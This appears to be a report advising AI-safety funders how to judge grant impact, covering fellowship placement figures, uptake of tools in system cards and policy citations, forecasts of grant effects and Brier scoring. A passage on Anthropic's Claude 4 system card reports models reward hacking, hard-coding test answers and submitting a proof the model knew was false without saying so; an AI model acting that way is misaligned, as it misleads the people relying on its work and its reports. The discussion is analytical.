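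The review also reports that the organisation had spent $4.8 million on advertisements and sponsored videos, and that its newsletter list, which is easy to count, doubled from about 279,000 at the end of 2022 to 563,000 at the end of 2024. An internal analysis in 2025 then found that the advertisements were not attracting promising users as cheaply as hoped. The organisation cut marketing from about $3 million a year to $1 million.

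The most useful placement figure from 80,000 Hours, and its smallest, is the 24 placements it knew of where its candidate searches had made some difference to who was hired. It had sent employers lists of candidates 491 times since 2023, so this is about one placement for every 20 searches. For 15 of the more recent cases, it explained its test, which was that the employer had not been considering the person and the person had not applied by another route. A hiring manager can confirm both facts in one email. The test doesn't show what the person would otherwise have done, which may have been an equally good job at another safety group.

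80,000 Hours now publishes its *Organisational reviews* as shorter updates every six months. The latest with available figures, the *Half-year update* for the end of 2025, describes a survey of 91 employers that uncovered about 181 new placements through the organisation's job board. The 45 employers who gave usable answers attributed about a fifth of their top candidates to the job board, but weaker applicants had also become more common. Some of the placements 80,000 Hours tracks are fellowships, including MATS, an AI-safety research programme that also counts its alumni. A funder that supports both 80,000 Hours and MATS could easily count the same person twice.

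### What MATS reports

MATS runs twelve-week research programmes in which fellows work with mentors from AI companies, nonprofits and government institutes. When it announced its 2026 programme, MATS said it had supported more than 450 researchers. It also said that 80% of the alumni who graduated before 2025 worked directly in AI safety or security, and that 10% had co-founded an AI safety startup.

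*Apply to MATS Summer 2026* gives another version of the claim, without limiting it by graduation date. It counts 446 fellows and says about 80% of alumni work in AI safety or security. The date matters because someone who finished in 2023 has had time to find a job and to leave it, while someone who finished last autumn may still be working on their fellowship project. A funder should use the figure that is limited by graduation date and ask whether "working directly" includes doctoral students, people on short grants and fellows on extensions.

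It should also ask how MATS found out where people work. *Where do MATS alumni go?* describes one source, a survey in the third quarter of 2025 with 123 respondents, and cautions that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to choose to take part. If the survey went to all 446 fellows, 28% answered. If the 80% came from a survey with that response rate, the true share among all alumni could be anywhere from 22% to 94%. Looking everyone up on public profiles would narrow this range a great deal and would take an intern a few days.

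The evidence on what fellows would have done otherwise comes mainly from the fellows themselves. In *MATS alumni impact analysis*, published in 2024, one of them credited the programme with a somewhat better outcome, reached more than six months sooner. Speed-ups like this are probably common among people who were already keen. The analysis also reports that 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. By contrast, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, says that the organisation "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". If he is right, this case may matter more than dozens of ordinary placements, so it should be examined with the kind of detailed questions that Cotra asked.

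MATS could now produce a better estimate. In summer 2026 it began reviewing applications centrally, whereas each mentor's stream had previously made its own selection. If that review ranks everyone on one list, a funder could pay someone to follow the 40 applicants just above the cut-off and the 40 just below it for two years. The lower group would serve as a control. Some of them will have joined other fellowships, which would shrink the gap between the two groups' later jobs, but a funder should want to know that too.

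### Jobs at frontier AI companies

One funder can count a placement at a company that builds the most advanced AI systems as a success, while another counts it as a harm. 80,000 Hours has treated some of these jobs as successes. Its 2018 review described three people as examples of top changes. One had been a policy adviser at OpenAI, and another was about to join OpenAI's policy research staff. The organisation also hoped to become a major source of candidates for the safety and policy teams at DeepMind and OpenAI.

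The argument in favour is that these companies decide how to train, test and release the models that could be dangerous. For example, the hypothetical detector is useless unless a developer's own staff run it and act on the result. Researchers at these companies can study unreleased models, see problems before outsiders do, and argue for caution in internal meetings. If careful people refuse these jobs, the companies will hire less careful people.

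Critics reply that a talented employee helps the company whatever the job title. Even safety work can help sell a model, and the revenue pays for the next, more powerful one. A respected safety team can reassure regulators and the public without changing any release. Staff who own shares, or whose friends do, may find it hard to call for a slowdown. The field also loses independent experts who could have criticised the company. On this view, it matters less who else would have taken the job, because the company would have had a harder time recruiting.

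The value of a safety hire at an AI company depends largely on how often safety staff change what the company does and how bad it is if AI development speeds up. A funder can gather some evidence on the first by asking alumni in these jobs which decisions they changed. No indicator can settle the second, which is the subject of the dispute about slowing AI development.

The role matters as well as the employer. A policy adviser, a researcher who tests models for deception and an engineer who works on pretraining (the stage in which a model learns most of its general abilities from large amounts of data) may all list the same company on their profiles. The 2024 analysis lists three alumni who described themselves as working on AI capabilities, two of them on pretraining at Anthropic. One of those two gave the job as "Alignment and pretraining", which is hard to classify as either safety or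 capabilities work. *MATS alumni impact analysis* deserves credit for listing all three, since two of them answered too late to be included in its statistics. But the alumni chose their own labels, and someone else in the same job might have ticked "AI safety".

A funder should therefore ask for company placements to be reported separately, by role, and decide in advance how much value to assign to each. It should also allow negative values. 80,000 Hours began tracking negative career changes in 2018 and found four, which it scored at −1. It had scored one earlier change at −10, so five of more than 2,000 changes had negative scores. A critic of AI companies would have scored some of the changes rated 100 at −100.

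### From the headline to a usable number

Suppose a fellowship costs $5 million for a cohort of 100 people and reports that 80% of its alumni work in AI safety. All numbers in this example are invented. The 80% figure alone doesn't show that the fellowship added 80 careers to the field. Some fellows gain a career in the field and others gain only a few months, so the example counts years of work over the first five years after the programme.

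| Question for the programme | What the funder learns | Years of work |
|---|---|---|
| What is the headline? | 80 of 100 alumni work in AI safety, for five years each | 400 |
| Who answered the survey? | Only 50 did, and 40 of them work in the field. Public profiles show that 20 of the other 50 do too, which makes 60 | 300 |
| What counts as working in the field? | 10 of the 60 are on short extensions paid for by the programme, which leaves 50 | 250 |
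| What would they have done otherwise? | Records of applicants who narrowly missed a place suggest that 35 of the 50 would have found similar jobs, on average six months later | 92 |
| Whom would the employers have hired instead? | In half of the cases, someone about as good, who now works outside the field | 46 |

The fourth question reduces the estimate the most. The 15 people who would not otherwise have entered the field contribute five years each, or 75 years, and the other 35 contribute half a year each, or 17.5. The last row is the least certain, because employers seldom know how good the runner-up would have been. The discount should be much smaller than half if safety groups have money but cannot fill their posts, and larger if hundreds of good people apply for each post.

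Suppose a fifth of the remaining 46 years are spent in jobs at frontier AI companies. A funder who thinks a year in such a job is worth two elsewhere would raise the total to about 55. One who thinks each such year undoes a year of good work would lower it to about 28. The cost per year of additional work is between $90,000 and $180,000, compared with $12,500 if the funder takes the headline at face value.

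The hypothetical detector grant costs $150,000 per researcher per year, including salaries. At $12,500 a year, the fellowship would have looked like the easy choice. But an employer still has to pay for the research years the fellowship adds, so it is the better use of money only if the field is short of good people rather than funds, or if its fellows are much better than the people the funder could hire directly.

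Few programmes can answer all of these questions at the first renewal. A funder with only an afternoon should ask for the programme's five best cases and permission to phone them. It should ask each of them what they were planning before they applied, which other groups helped them, and what they would be doing now if the programme had turned them down. If all five would have much the same job anyway, the other 95 are unlikely to justify renewing the grant.

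## Reading adoption by AI companies and citations in policy documents

AI companies and governments can act directly on the risk from AI, so their use of a grantee's work is evidence closer to impact than a paper, an academic citation or a new job. They often record this use in a document the funder can look up, such as a system card or an official report. But a sentence in such a document may look much the same whether someone spent ten minutes reading the work or a company delayed a release because of it.

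### Four degrees of uptake

| Degree | At an AI company | In a government | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention | A footnote in a system card cites the detector paper | A report includes the paper in its references | The document, which anyone can search |
| Trial | A safety team runs the detector on one model | An agency pilots the method or asks the team for a briefing | Sometimes a sentence in a system card or a record of testimony, often nothing |
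| Routine use | The company runs the detector on every major model, or requires it in its safety policy | An agency adopts the method as a standard, or uses the team's definition in its guidance | The same tool in one system card after another, or the text of the policy or guidance |
| Changed decision | The company retrains, delays or withholds a model because of the result | The government passes, amends or drops a rule because of the work | Usually the change, but seldom the reason for it |

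The table lists evidence of impact from weakest to strongest, but an organisation can skip steps. A company can stop a release after a single trial of a tool, or run the tool on every model for years without changing anything. Public evidence is worse for the more important kinds of uptake. Anyone can find a citation in a footnote, but a company that postpones a model may give no reason, and a minister who drops a clause rarely names the briefing that persuaded her.

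### Outside work in system cards

Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for inspecting AI systems, makes Docent, a tool for analysing transcripts of what a model wrote and did. In the May 2025 system card for its two Claude 4 models, Anthropic wrote that it had used Docent and its own tool, Clio, to review a sample of the model's behaviour at various stages of training. The sentence that mentions Docent links to Transluce's website but does not name the organisation.

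The review found that in some training episodes the model engaged in *reward hacking*, satisfying the rules of a task while dodging its purpose. In others, Anthropic had accidentally set an impossible task. One was to prove an inequality that is false when all three variables equal −1. The model's reasoning text shows that it had worked this out, but it still submitted a plausible-looking proof without saying that the inequality was false.

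A developer ran Docent on an important model and found something, which is stronger evidence of adoption than a mention. It is harder to show that Docent changed a decision. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic lists its responses to reward hacking, including closer monitoring and training tasks that are harder to cheat on, and reports that Claude Opus 4 hard-coded answers 67% less often than an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. But it does not connect any of these changes to Docent. It also had Clio, and it already knew about the problem from Sonnet 3.7. If Transluce claimed credit for part of the 67% reduction, a funder should ask Anthropic which problems Docent found that Clio would have missed.

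The same card gives far more space to another outside group, Eleos AI Research, which studies whether AI systems might have interests that matter morally. Eleos interviewed the model at length, and Anthropic quotes its findings over more than a page. The difference in space is weak evidence of the groups' relative influence. Readers want to know who gave an outside opinion, so a developer has much less reason to name the software its staff used to read transcripts than to name an assessor. FutureSearch describes this as current industry practice, in which developers name evaluation partners such as METR or Apollo Research, or broad testing frameworks, more readily than specific tools for analysing transcripts.

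One example of a bare mention is a footnote in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) that cites a paper whose title begins "Stress testing deliberative alignment". In October 2025 Anthropic revised the card to correct the name of the paper's first author. It also revised the Claude 4 card, raising one of Opus 4's reward-hacking rates from 5% to 19% after finding an error. A funder that relies on a system card should therefore check for a newer version.

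None of these entries documents a changed decision. The clearest case is still Google's response to FAR.AI's test of Gemini, and that account comes from FAR.AI's funder.

### Silence, substitutes and adoption for show

FutureSearch found no mention of Transluce's tools in any flagship system card from Anthropic or OpenAI after Claude 4. There are at least three possible explanations: the companies may have stopped using Transluce's Docent, built their own replacements, or continued to use it without mentioning it. Transluce says that Docent is widely used, which would fit the third explanation, but a grantee's claim about its own work is weak evidence.

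A replacement can be good or bad news for the funder. The UK's AI Security Institute has built and released Inspect Scout, a tool similar to Transluce's Docent. If the institute's staff built it because they had seen what Docent could do, Transluce has had an effect that a count of Docent users would miss. If they would have built it anyway, Transluce's effect is smaller than Docent's early adoption suggested. Mentions of Docent fall in both cases, so the funder has to ask the institute's staff which one happened.

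Funding can also raise a public indicator without changing use much. FutureSearch expects Transluce's extra funding to work mainly by promoting disclosure norms, such as the AEF-1 transparency standard, which would lead developers to publicly document tools they already use privately. Better disclosure is valuable because outsiders could check developers' claims about their tests. But the number of system cards that name Docent could rise even if the same people keep using it for the same things.

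Some adoption is mostly for appearance. A developer can run an outside test that its model is sure to pass, or test an early version and release a different one. Eleos first assessed an intermediate version of Claude Opus 4, then checked its findings on the final one. A similar check on the released version is worth looking for in any model card. A developer's statement, made before the test, of which score would make it postpone the release would be better evidence.

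Regulators can do the same thing. Founders Pledge warns that legal mandates for testing produce the appearance of safety unless the tests cover the right risks, give comparable results and build on earlier rounds. It funded FAR.AI and Apart Research to write manipulation tests that the EU AI Office needs. The Office lacks the staff to write the tests itself, so it will almost certainly use them, and that use will be weak evidence of their quality. A funder would learn more from whether the tests flag a model that other evidence shows to be manipulative, and from how the Office responds.

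Fast adoption can also mean that the work helps the company sell its product. Customers who pay for a coding assistant do not want code that passes the tests without doing the job, so finding and fixing this behavior, known as reward hacking, makes Claude both more trustworthy and more profitable. In Anthropic's tests with impossible coding tasks, Opus 4 cheated 19% of the time when told not to, compared with 80% for Sonnet 3.7. Grants for such work deserve less credit, both because some of the benefit goes to making powerful models more attractive and because a company with a commercial reason to solve the problem would probably have paid to solve it without the grant.

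For the hypothetical detector, the funder planned to send five emails to developers. To tell the degrees of uptake apart, each email could ask:

- On which models did you run the detector, and did they include the version you released?
- What would you have used if it had not existed?
- What did you do differently because of the result, or what would you have done if the score had been bad?
- Do you still use it, and which team does?

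The last question distinguishes a safety team that checks releases from a product team that wants happier customers. If a developer answers in confidence, the funder can use the answer for its decision but can't publish it.

### How databases find policy citations

Governments publish far more than AI companies do, and several databases now search their documents for references to research. Overton, which launched in 2019, indexes more than 22 million documents from over 2,700 sources, including governments, think tanks and international bodies.

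According to Overton's *How are scholarly references matched in policy documents?*, the company's software picks out passages that look like references, along with details such as the title and year. It then searches Crossref, a registry where publishers record their papers' DOIs (permanent codes that each identify one work). Each search result gets a score for its similarity to the passage, and a score above a set threshold counts as a match. A high threshold prevents false matches but misses some real ones, and Overton would rather miss a reference than match it wrongly.

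According to Virginia Tech, Overton puts its failure rate at about 5% for references to works it can recognise. Overton's *Using policy related metrics responsibly in research assessment* lists sources that cause trouble, including older books without DOIs and documents in some languages with unfamiliar citation styles. Much AI-safety writing has the same problem. Forum posts have no DOIs, and arXiv preprints get theirs from DataCite rather than Crossref, so a Crossref search may miss them. Overton can pick up a think tank's report without a DOI if it indexes that think tank, because it separately tracks about 10 million citations between policy documents.

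Officials also use work without citing it. The United Nations University searches Overton's full text for the names of its institutes, which finds documents that mention an institute without referring to a paper. A funder can search the same way for a grantee's name and for any unusual term the grantee coined.

Policy citation counts depend as much on which documents a database includes as on how well it matches references to papers. In *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy*, Murat, Fang and colleagues (2026) examined 17.5 million documents in the Overton database and found that only 7.7% cited any research. The share was 4.7% for government documents, 20.9% for documents from intergovernmental organisations and 31.0% for documents from think tanks. Governments publish most of the documents, but these shares imply that about a quarter of the documents that cite research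 come from think tanks. The database counts a citation in a think tank report as a policy citation even if the think tank shares a funder with the grantee and no official has read the report.

References to research were also least common in documents on politics and law, which cover much of AI governance. Murat and colleagues suggest that officials may consult research without citing it and the software may miss some references, so a low count of policy citations for an AI-governance group is weak evidence of failure.

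A funder also needs to know how often policy documents cite research in general. *How relevant is climate change research for climate change policy?* (2022) reports that documents in Overton had cited nearly 5% of the items with a DOI in Scopus, a large database of academic work. Murat and colleagues describe two earlier studies that used another service, Altmetric, and found rates of 0.32% and 1.12% in different sets of papers. A paper with one policy citation is therefore ahead of at least 90% of all research, but most of that research was never meant for policymakers. It is fairer to compare an AI-governance group with a research unit that exists to inform policy.

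### What a policy citation shows

Tunn, Alderdice and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Overton and Altmetric as tools for tracking healthcare research use*, studied a University of Oxford unit that works on the health of mothers and newborns. The British government funds the unit to supply evidence to policymakers. Overton returned 188 documents that cited the unit's 110 articles, and one of the researchers read them all. After the team merged translations and new editions and removed errors and other ineligible documents, 115 remained. In 14 of the removed documents, the article appeared only in a list of evidence that the writers had decided to exclude. Altmetric added 19 citations, bringing the total to 134, so Overton alone had missed at least 14% of them.

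Policy documents had cited 43 of the 110 articles (39%), whereas academic papers had cited 94%. The median wait between an article's publication and a policy citation was 183 weeks, about three and a half years. If the detector paper comes out in month ten and follows this pattern, policy documents would start citing it well after the renewal decision in month twenty. The unit's first programme had four policy citations six years after it began and 112 by late 2024. Overton's thin coverage of older documents may explain part of the rise, but a funder that ended the unit for lack of citations would still have underestimated how often policy documents would later cite its work.

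How quickly policy documents cited the research depended heavily on demand. The unit's second programme collected 22 citations within about six years, 16 of them to research on Covid-19. AI policy may well have similar moments, when an incident makes officials look for existing evidence. A group cited at such a moment may only have picked the right subject early, though funders should value that skill too.

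Reading the sentences around the citations was the most useful step. Several documents cited an article on fathers' involvement in childcare as general background. An article on the cost of stillbirths had a more definite effect on one analysis in Ghana. It suggested that care for a stillbirth costs 10–70% more than care for a live birth, and the analysts used the midpoint, 40%, to adjust a cost of 2,000 cedis to 2,800. A different range would have changed the result, and funders can rarely trace a citation's effect this directly.

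Newson, Rychetnik and colleagues (2018), in *Does citation matter?*, started from the other end. They collected 86 documents on childhood obesity from the government of New South Wales, and looked for research in them. They use three terms for what officials do with research:

- *Instrumental use*: officials apply the research directly to a problem, as the analysts in Ghana did.
- *Conceptual use*: the research changes how officials understand a problem, perhaps without affecting any one decision.
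- *Symbolic use*: officials cite the research to justify something they had already decided.

Newson and colleagues often could not tell from a document whether research had been used instrumentally or symbolically, and they could not detect conceptual use at all. They concluded that a citation shows the policy writers had access to the research and found it relevant to the subject. Some papers may have been cited frequently because earlier policy documents had cited them for the same point.

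The study also found gaps that no database would have caught. Of the 86 documents, 28% were not public and 37% had no references. Only 21 were public and cited peer-reviewed research on obesity. Some documents quoted findings without a source. In a submission to a national inquiry, the health department acknowledged that it had copied passages word for word from reports it had commissioned. Those reports appear to have influenced policy more than most journal articles did, which matters for AI governance, where much of the work takes the form of reports and briefings. The study covered one policy area in one Australian state, and one person did all the coding, so the percentages may not carry over. But an AI strategy written by a few officials under time pressure could easily have the same gaps.

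Szomszor and Adie (2022), in *Overton*, found that policy citations correlate weakly with peer reviewers' impact scores in some fields. Adie founded Overton, so he had an interest in finding a stronger correlation. A weak correlation supports using the Overton database to find policy documents, so that the funder can read the relevant pages and call the people who wrote them, but it does not support ranking grantees by their total citations.

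### Recommendations, memos and the text of laws

The grantee that presented 20 policy recommendations to Lewars's client was reporting outputs. Policymakers had at least partly implemented four of them, which might count as changed decisions, but a funder would need to know more about each. If the government had announced three of the four before the grantee published anything, the grantee could claim credit for at most one. Partial implementation may also have no effect on any company, as when a government promises a new AI regulator and then appoints only an advisory panel.

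Lewars's best cases are the projects that could point to wording in an enacted law and show that it came from their own publications. This is unusually good public evidence, because people rarely write the same unusual sentence by chance and because a law binds companies in a way that a report does not. A funder can check such a claim in an afternoon:

1. Find the earliest draft of the bill that contains the wording, and confirm that the grantee published it first.
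2. Search older laws and other groups' proposals for the same wording, since both the grantee and the drafter may have copied it from somewhere else.
3. Work out what the words do. A definition that decides which AI models the law covers matters far more than a phrase in the preamble.
4. Ask the drafter what the bill would have contained otherwise.

The last step is still necessary, because a drafter who uses one group's definition may have had three equally good ones to choose from. The law also has to survive later amendments and be enforced.

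The ignored memo to the National Security Council is the opposite case. The organisation that had placed its author in government counted access as influence, although the decision had already gone against the memo's advice. One ignored memo is not enough to judge the placement a failure, because good advisers lose many arguments. The funder should ask for a list of every decision the adviser worked on that year, with what they advised and what happened.

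Many advisers will leave almost no public record of their influence, because officials are unlikely to cite an adviser who gave them a helpful paragraph. *The invisible side of AI governance*, an essay by someone who does this work, describes a gradual move from the "bazooka" approach, in which a campaigner arrives with fixed talking points, towards acting as an assistant or adviser to officials. Funders can ask for the names of two officials willing to speak in confidence. Otherwise they will tend to favour groups that work in public, whether or not those groups achieve more.

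### FutureSearch's forecasts of uptake

FutureSearch's 2026 exercise is the most systematic attempt so far to predict this sort of uptake for AI-safety grants. In late July the company used AI agents to search funding sites and fundraising posts, and found about two dozen proposals. It kept 18 that were still open and suited its question, which was whether a named outsider would take a costly, documented action. Its AI forecaster answered this question three times for each proposal, once assuming a donor gave nothing, once assuming part of the money, and once assuming all of it. The forecaster ran an average of 78 searches per proposal.

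| Proposal | What has to happen by the end of 2028 | Full request | Chance with nothing | Chance with full sum | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Its statements list 250 parliamentarians from G7 countries outside the US or the European Parliament | $1m | 39% | 70% | 31 |
| Evitable | Two national politicians or civil-society groups join or cite its campaigns | $1.49m | 57% | 83% | 26 |
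| Apart Research | Two unconnected safety groups build on or cite its research | $820,000 | 37% | 59% | 22 |
| Token taxes | An official document or proceeding cites its memo | $370,000 | 41% | 62% | 21 |
| Palisade Research | Two congressional hearings or US government publications cite its findings | $1.13m | 40% | 59% | 19 |
| AI Digest | Government bodies, national media or policy processes cite it three times | $682,000 | 47% | 65% | 18 |
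| Center on Long-Term Risk | Two outside publications build on its research | $400,000 | 38% | 55% | 17 |
| GPAI Policy Lab | An outside body uses, pilots or formally cites its proof-of-training work | $2.47m | 11% | 27% | 16 |
| Foresight Institute AI Nodes | Unconnected safety groups adopt two outputs | $503,000 | 16% | 29% | 13 |
| Standalone world-models | A recognised safety group adopts its outputs | $200,000 | 21% | 34% | 13 |
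| Understanding Trust | Two safety groups adopt its research | $144,000 | 22% | 33% | 11 |
| Transluce | Two frontier developers or safety institutes document its tools in official evaluations | $1.96m | 21% | 31% | 10 |
| AI Safety Camp | Recognised safety groups adopt two outputs | $50,000 | 16% | 26% | 10 |
| Forethought | Two official documents cite its research as a basis for action | $2.9m | 12% | 21% | 9 |
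| AI Futures Project | Two official government settings use its materials | $456,000 | 43% | 52% | 9 |
| PauseAI US | Ten members of Congress sign its letter | $450,000 | 7% | 15% | 8 |
| Timaeus | Two unconnected safety groups use or extend its methods | $589,000 | 46% | 49% | 3 |
| Tarbell Center | Two official proceedings cite journalism it supported | $171,000 | 78% | 81% | 3 |

The proposals share one general question, but their targets require different degrees of uptake. Tarbell needs only mentions, while Transluce needs developers or institutes to use its tools and document that use. Of the six projects that need outsiders to adopt their work or document using it, only Timaeus has a forecast above 34%, even with full funding. The forecaster also lowered many of its estimates slightly because official bodies and AI companies seldom give outside groups formal credit. The lack of formal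 credit explains much of Forethought's low estimates, since other researchers cite its work heavily and it already advises staff at AI companies.

The rule that only new work counts makes an established group look less influential than it is. The AI Futures Project published its best-known scenarios, including "AI 2027", before August 2026, so if a government relied on them next year, that would not count toward the project's target. The rule still makes sense for a donor who wants to know what new money will do.

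### Why the gain from funding differs from the probability

Ranking the proposals by their chance of success puts Evitable and Tarbell at the top. Ranking them by gain, the difference between the forecasts with and without the donation, puts ControlAI first and Tarbell joint last. The gain is the right place to start, because it is all the donor is paying for. The forecast without the donation is often high because other donors may step in and many of the groups already have money. Timaeus is an extreme case, because after its merger into Resolution a further $589,000 barely affects whether others use its methods.

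The two forecasts also show how much credit the donation would deserve if the target were met. Assume that the money never makes success less likely. Then

chance that the donation was decisive, given success = (P₁ − P₀) / P₁

where P₁ is the forecast with full funding and P₀ the forecast with none. For ControlAI this is 31/70, or 44%. It is 32% for Transluce, 59% for GPAI Policy Lab and 4% for Tarbell. GPAI Policy Lab would therefore give its donor the strongest claim to credit if it succeeded, although it probably won't succeed.

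The partial sums show that the early money does more:

| Proposal | Partial sum | Forecast with partial sum | Cost per point, partial sum | Cost per point, rest of the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | $250,000 | 54% | $17,000 | $47,000 |
| GPAI Policy Lab | $250,000 | 16% | $50,000 | $202,000 |
| Transluce | $500,000 | 25% | $125,000 | $243,000 |

FutureSearch estimates that the first $250,000 would bring ControlAI 25 to 45 extra signatures, mainly through modest expansion in Canada and Germany. The full million would roughly double its capacity outside the US and signal to other funders that the campaign is worth backing, but a shortage of suitable local staff and unpredictable politics would limit its effect.

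These costs are not directly comparable. AI Safety Camp looks cheapest at $5,000 per point, but one point of its target may be worth much less than one point of Transluce's. The gain from a donation also depends on where FutureSearch set the target. ControlAI would probably reach a target of 150 parliamentarians without the donation and miss a target of 1,000 even with it, so in both cases the same campaign and donation would show a smaller gain. FutureSearch warns that the order of its list does not show which proposals are worthier.

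FutureSearch sells the forecaster, so its comparison with the general-purpose agent should be read with care. The agent made mistakes about ControlAI, describing an evaluation as independent when its authors overlapped with the group's staff. But it found two relevant facts about GPAI Policy Lab that FutureSearch's forecaster had missed. The lab's chief executive sits on the scientific panel that advises on the EU's AI Act, and enforcement of the Act's rules for general-purpose AI began in August 2026, which should create demand for proof of how a company trained its model. The agent put the lab's chance without a donation at 28%, compared with FutureSearch's 11%. This 17-point gap is larger than the 16 points that a $2.47 million donation is supposed to add.

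FutureSearch says its tool has beaten the leading general-purpose agents on thousands of other questions. We won't know whether it was right about these 18 proposals until the end of 2028 at the earliest, but we can check progress toward some targets sooner. By FutureSearch's count, ControlAI started with 120 to 130 qualifying names, so it needs a little over four new ones a month. If its lists have fewer than about 175 names at the end of July 2027, the campaign is behind schedule, and a donor who has given only the first $250,000 would want to know that before sending the rest.

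## Scoring indicators against forecasts and updating

In the plan for the detector grant, the researchers estimated a 90% chance that they would publish a working detector, a 45% chance that it would pass the independent test, a 14% chance that a developer would confirm running it, and a 3% chance that a developer would change a model or a release. Suppose the funder agreed and logged all four as its own forecasts. As each deadline passes, the funder learns about both the grant and its own judgement.

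### The Brier score

For each forecast, the funder writes down the exact statement, the probability, the deadline and the person who will judge it, and later adds the verdict. The usual way to score such a log is the *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average squared distance between the forecasts and what happened:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and yᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who is always certain and always right scores 0, one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and one who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

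Suppose the team publishes its paper and passes the independent test, but no developer confirms using the detector or changes anything. The penalties for the four forecasts are 0.01, 0.30, 0.02 and 0.001, which average 0.08. They measure how accurate the funder's forecasts were, not how well the grant is going. Passing the test was the best news about the grant, but it brought the largest penalty because the funder had thought the team slightly more likely to fail.

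Under the Brier score, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, calls a score with this property "proper". If a grantmaker believes a milestone has a 70% chance, she can expect a penalty of 0.21 for writing 70%. If she writes 90% to make the grant look stronger, she can expect 0.25, the same as for writing 50%. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, warns that a prize for the best score destroys the incentive to report honestly, because people who are slightly behind will gamble on extreme forecasts.

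### What the score is made of

In 1973 Allan Murphy showed how to split the Brier score into three parts. The funder first groups its forecasts, so that all those of about 30% go together. For group k, let wₖ be its share of all forecasts, pₖ the probability given, and qₖ the share of its events that happened. Let b be the share of events that happened across all groups (the base rate). Then

Brier score = Σ wₖ(pₖ − qₖ)² − Σ wₖ(qₖ − b)² + b(1 − b)

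- *Calibration error*, the first sum, measures how far the stated probabilities are from how often the events happened. It is zero if exactly 30% of the events forecast at 30% happen, and so on for every group.
- *Resolution*, the second sum, measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not. It is zero if events forecast at 80% happen no more often than events forecast at 20%. Higher resolution lowers the score, hence the minus sign.
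- *Base-rate uncertainty*, the last term, is the score for giving the base rate every time. It depends on the events and not on the forecaster's skill.

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) expands the average penalty within a group, qₖ(pₖ − 1)² + (1 − qₖ)pₖ², into (pₖ − qₖ)² + qₖ(1 − qₖ). Averaged over the groups, the first term is the calibration error, and the second equals base-rate uncertainty minus resolution.

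For example, a funder makes ten forecasts at 80% and ten at 30%. Seven of the first group come true and three of the second. The base rate is 50%, so base-rate uncertainty is 0.25. The share that came true in each group is 20 points from the base rate, so resolution is 0.04. The 80% forecasts are off by 10 points and the 30% forecasts are right, so calibration error is 0.005. The score is 0.005 − 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.215.

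Because of the last term, a funder should not compare its score with another funder's. If grantees meet 90% of the targets in a portfolio, a funder who forecasts 90% every time scores 0.09 without knowing anything about individual grants. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, adds that calibration is easy to fake, for instance by forecasting a 50% chance of heads for each toss of a fair coin.

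### Open Philanthropy's record

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has published an unusually detailed record of its forecasts. The internal write-up for each grant had an optional section for predictions, each with a confidence level and a date. The predictions went into a database, and staff later marked each one true, false or not assessed, usually when the grant came up for renewal. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reports that staff had made 2,850 predictions by March 2022. Of these, 1,345 were ready for scoring, and staff had judged 743 true or false.

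| Stated confidence | Predictions | Came true | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 44 | 5 | 11% |
| 10–20% | 42 | 10 | 24% |
| 20–30% | 73 | 20 | 27% |
| 30–40% | 60 | 24 | 40% |
| 40–50% | 151 | 69 | 46% |
| 50–60% | 100 | 64 | 64% |
| 60–70% | 130 | 86 | 66% |
| 70–80% | 94 | 65 | 69% |
| 80–90% | 41 | 34 | 83% |
| Above 90% | 8 | 5 | 63% |

The mean Brier score was 0.217, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50%. Prieto (2022), in *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?*, a set of slides for a workshop, splits it as follows:

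0.004 (calibration error) − 0.037 (resolution) + 0.250 (base-rate uncertainty) = 0.217

The last two figures match the counts in the table. About 51% of the predictions came true, which gives a base-rate uncertainty of 0.250. The spread of the shares around 51% gives a resolution of 0.037.

A calibration error of 0.004 means that the stated probabilities were typically about 6 percentage points off. Some of that error is due to chance, because the share of a small group of forecasts that comes true will often differ from the true probability. The correction Siegert describes for this lowers the table's calibration error to about 0.001 and its resolution to about 0.034. So Open Philanthropy's staff were well calibrated overall.

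The exception is the group above 90%, where only five of eight predictions came true. Eight is a small number, but if each had a 95% chance of coming true, three or more would fail only about once in 170 tries. Even allowing for this being the worst of ten groups, the staff were probably overconfident when they felt nearly certain. These eight were only about 1% of the scored predictions.

Resolution was much weaker, at 0.037 out of a possible 0.25. Two-thirds of it came from the 200 predictions with confidence up to 30% or between 80% and 90%. Half of the predictions were between 40% and 70%, where they did little to separate successes from failures. Prieto reports a colleague's explanation that people can become calibrated by reflecting on the limits of what they know, whereas resolution requires research into each question. Staff produced most of the forecasts in seconds or minutes. A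 commenter on the version Open Philanthropy posted on a forum raised another possibility, that staff chose the questions they were most unsure about. If so, resolution was low partly because the questions were hard, and spending another hour on each would help less.

For comparison, Prieto gives a score of 0.21 for untrained first-year participants in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, and 0.15 for the community on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. But both groups answered different questions from Open Philanthropy's staff and could update their forecasts, while the staff forecast each question only once.

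### How far to trust the record

The person who made a prediction usually also scored it, because they were the one talking to the grantee. They could have picked easy questions or given themselves the benefit of the doubt on ambiguous ones without noticing. Outside judges would avoid this, but Prieto points out that they would need confidential information and a lot of background, and might annoy grantees. A colleague could do an easier check by re-scoring 20 random predictions using the same emails and reports. If the two scorers disagree on more than one or two predictions, the wording is too vague or the scoring too generous.

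Another problem is that 602 of the 1,345 predictions ready for scoring had no true-or-false verdict. Staff had not yet scored 487 of them, often because they were waiting for a renewal decision, and had marked the other 115 "not assessed" because the wording was vague, checking would have taken too long, or a condition had not been met. To bring the average for all 1,345 up to 0.25, the missing predictions would need to average about 0.29, considerably worse than always saying 50%. That seems unlikely, so the forecasters probably had some skill, but their average across all the predictions could easily be somewhat worse than 0.217.

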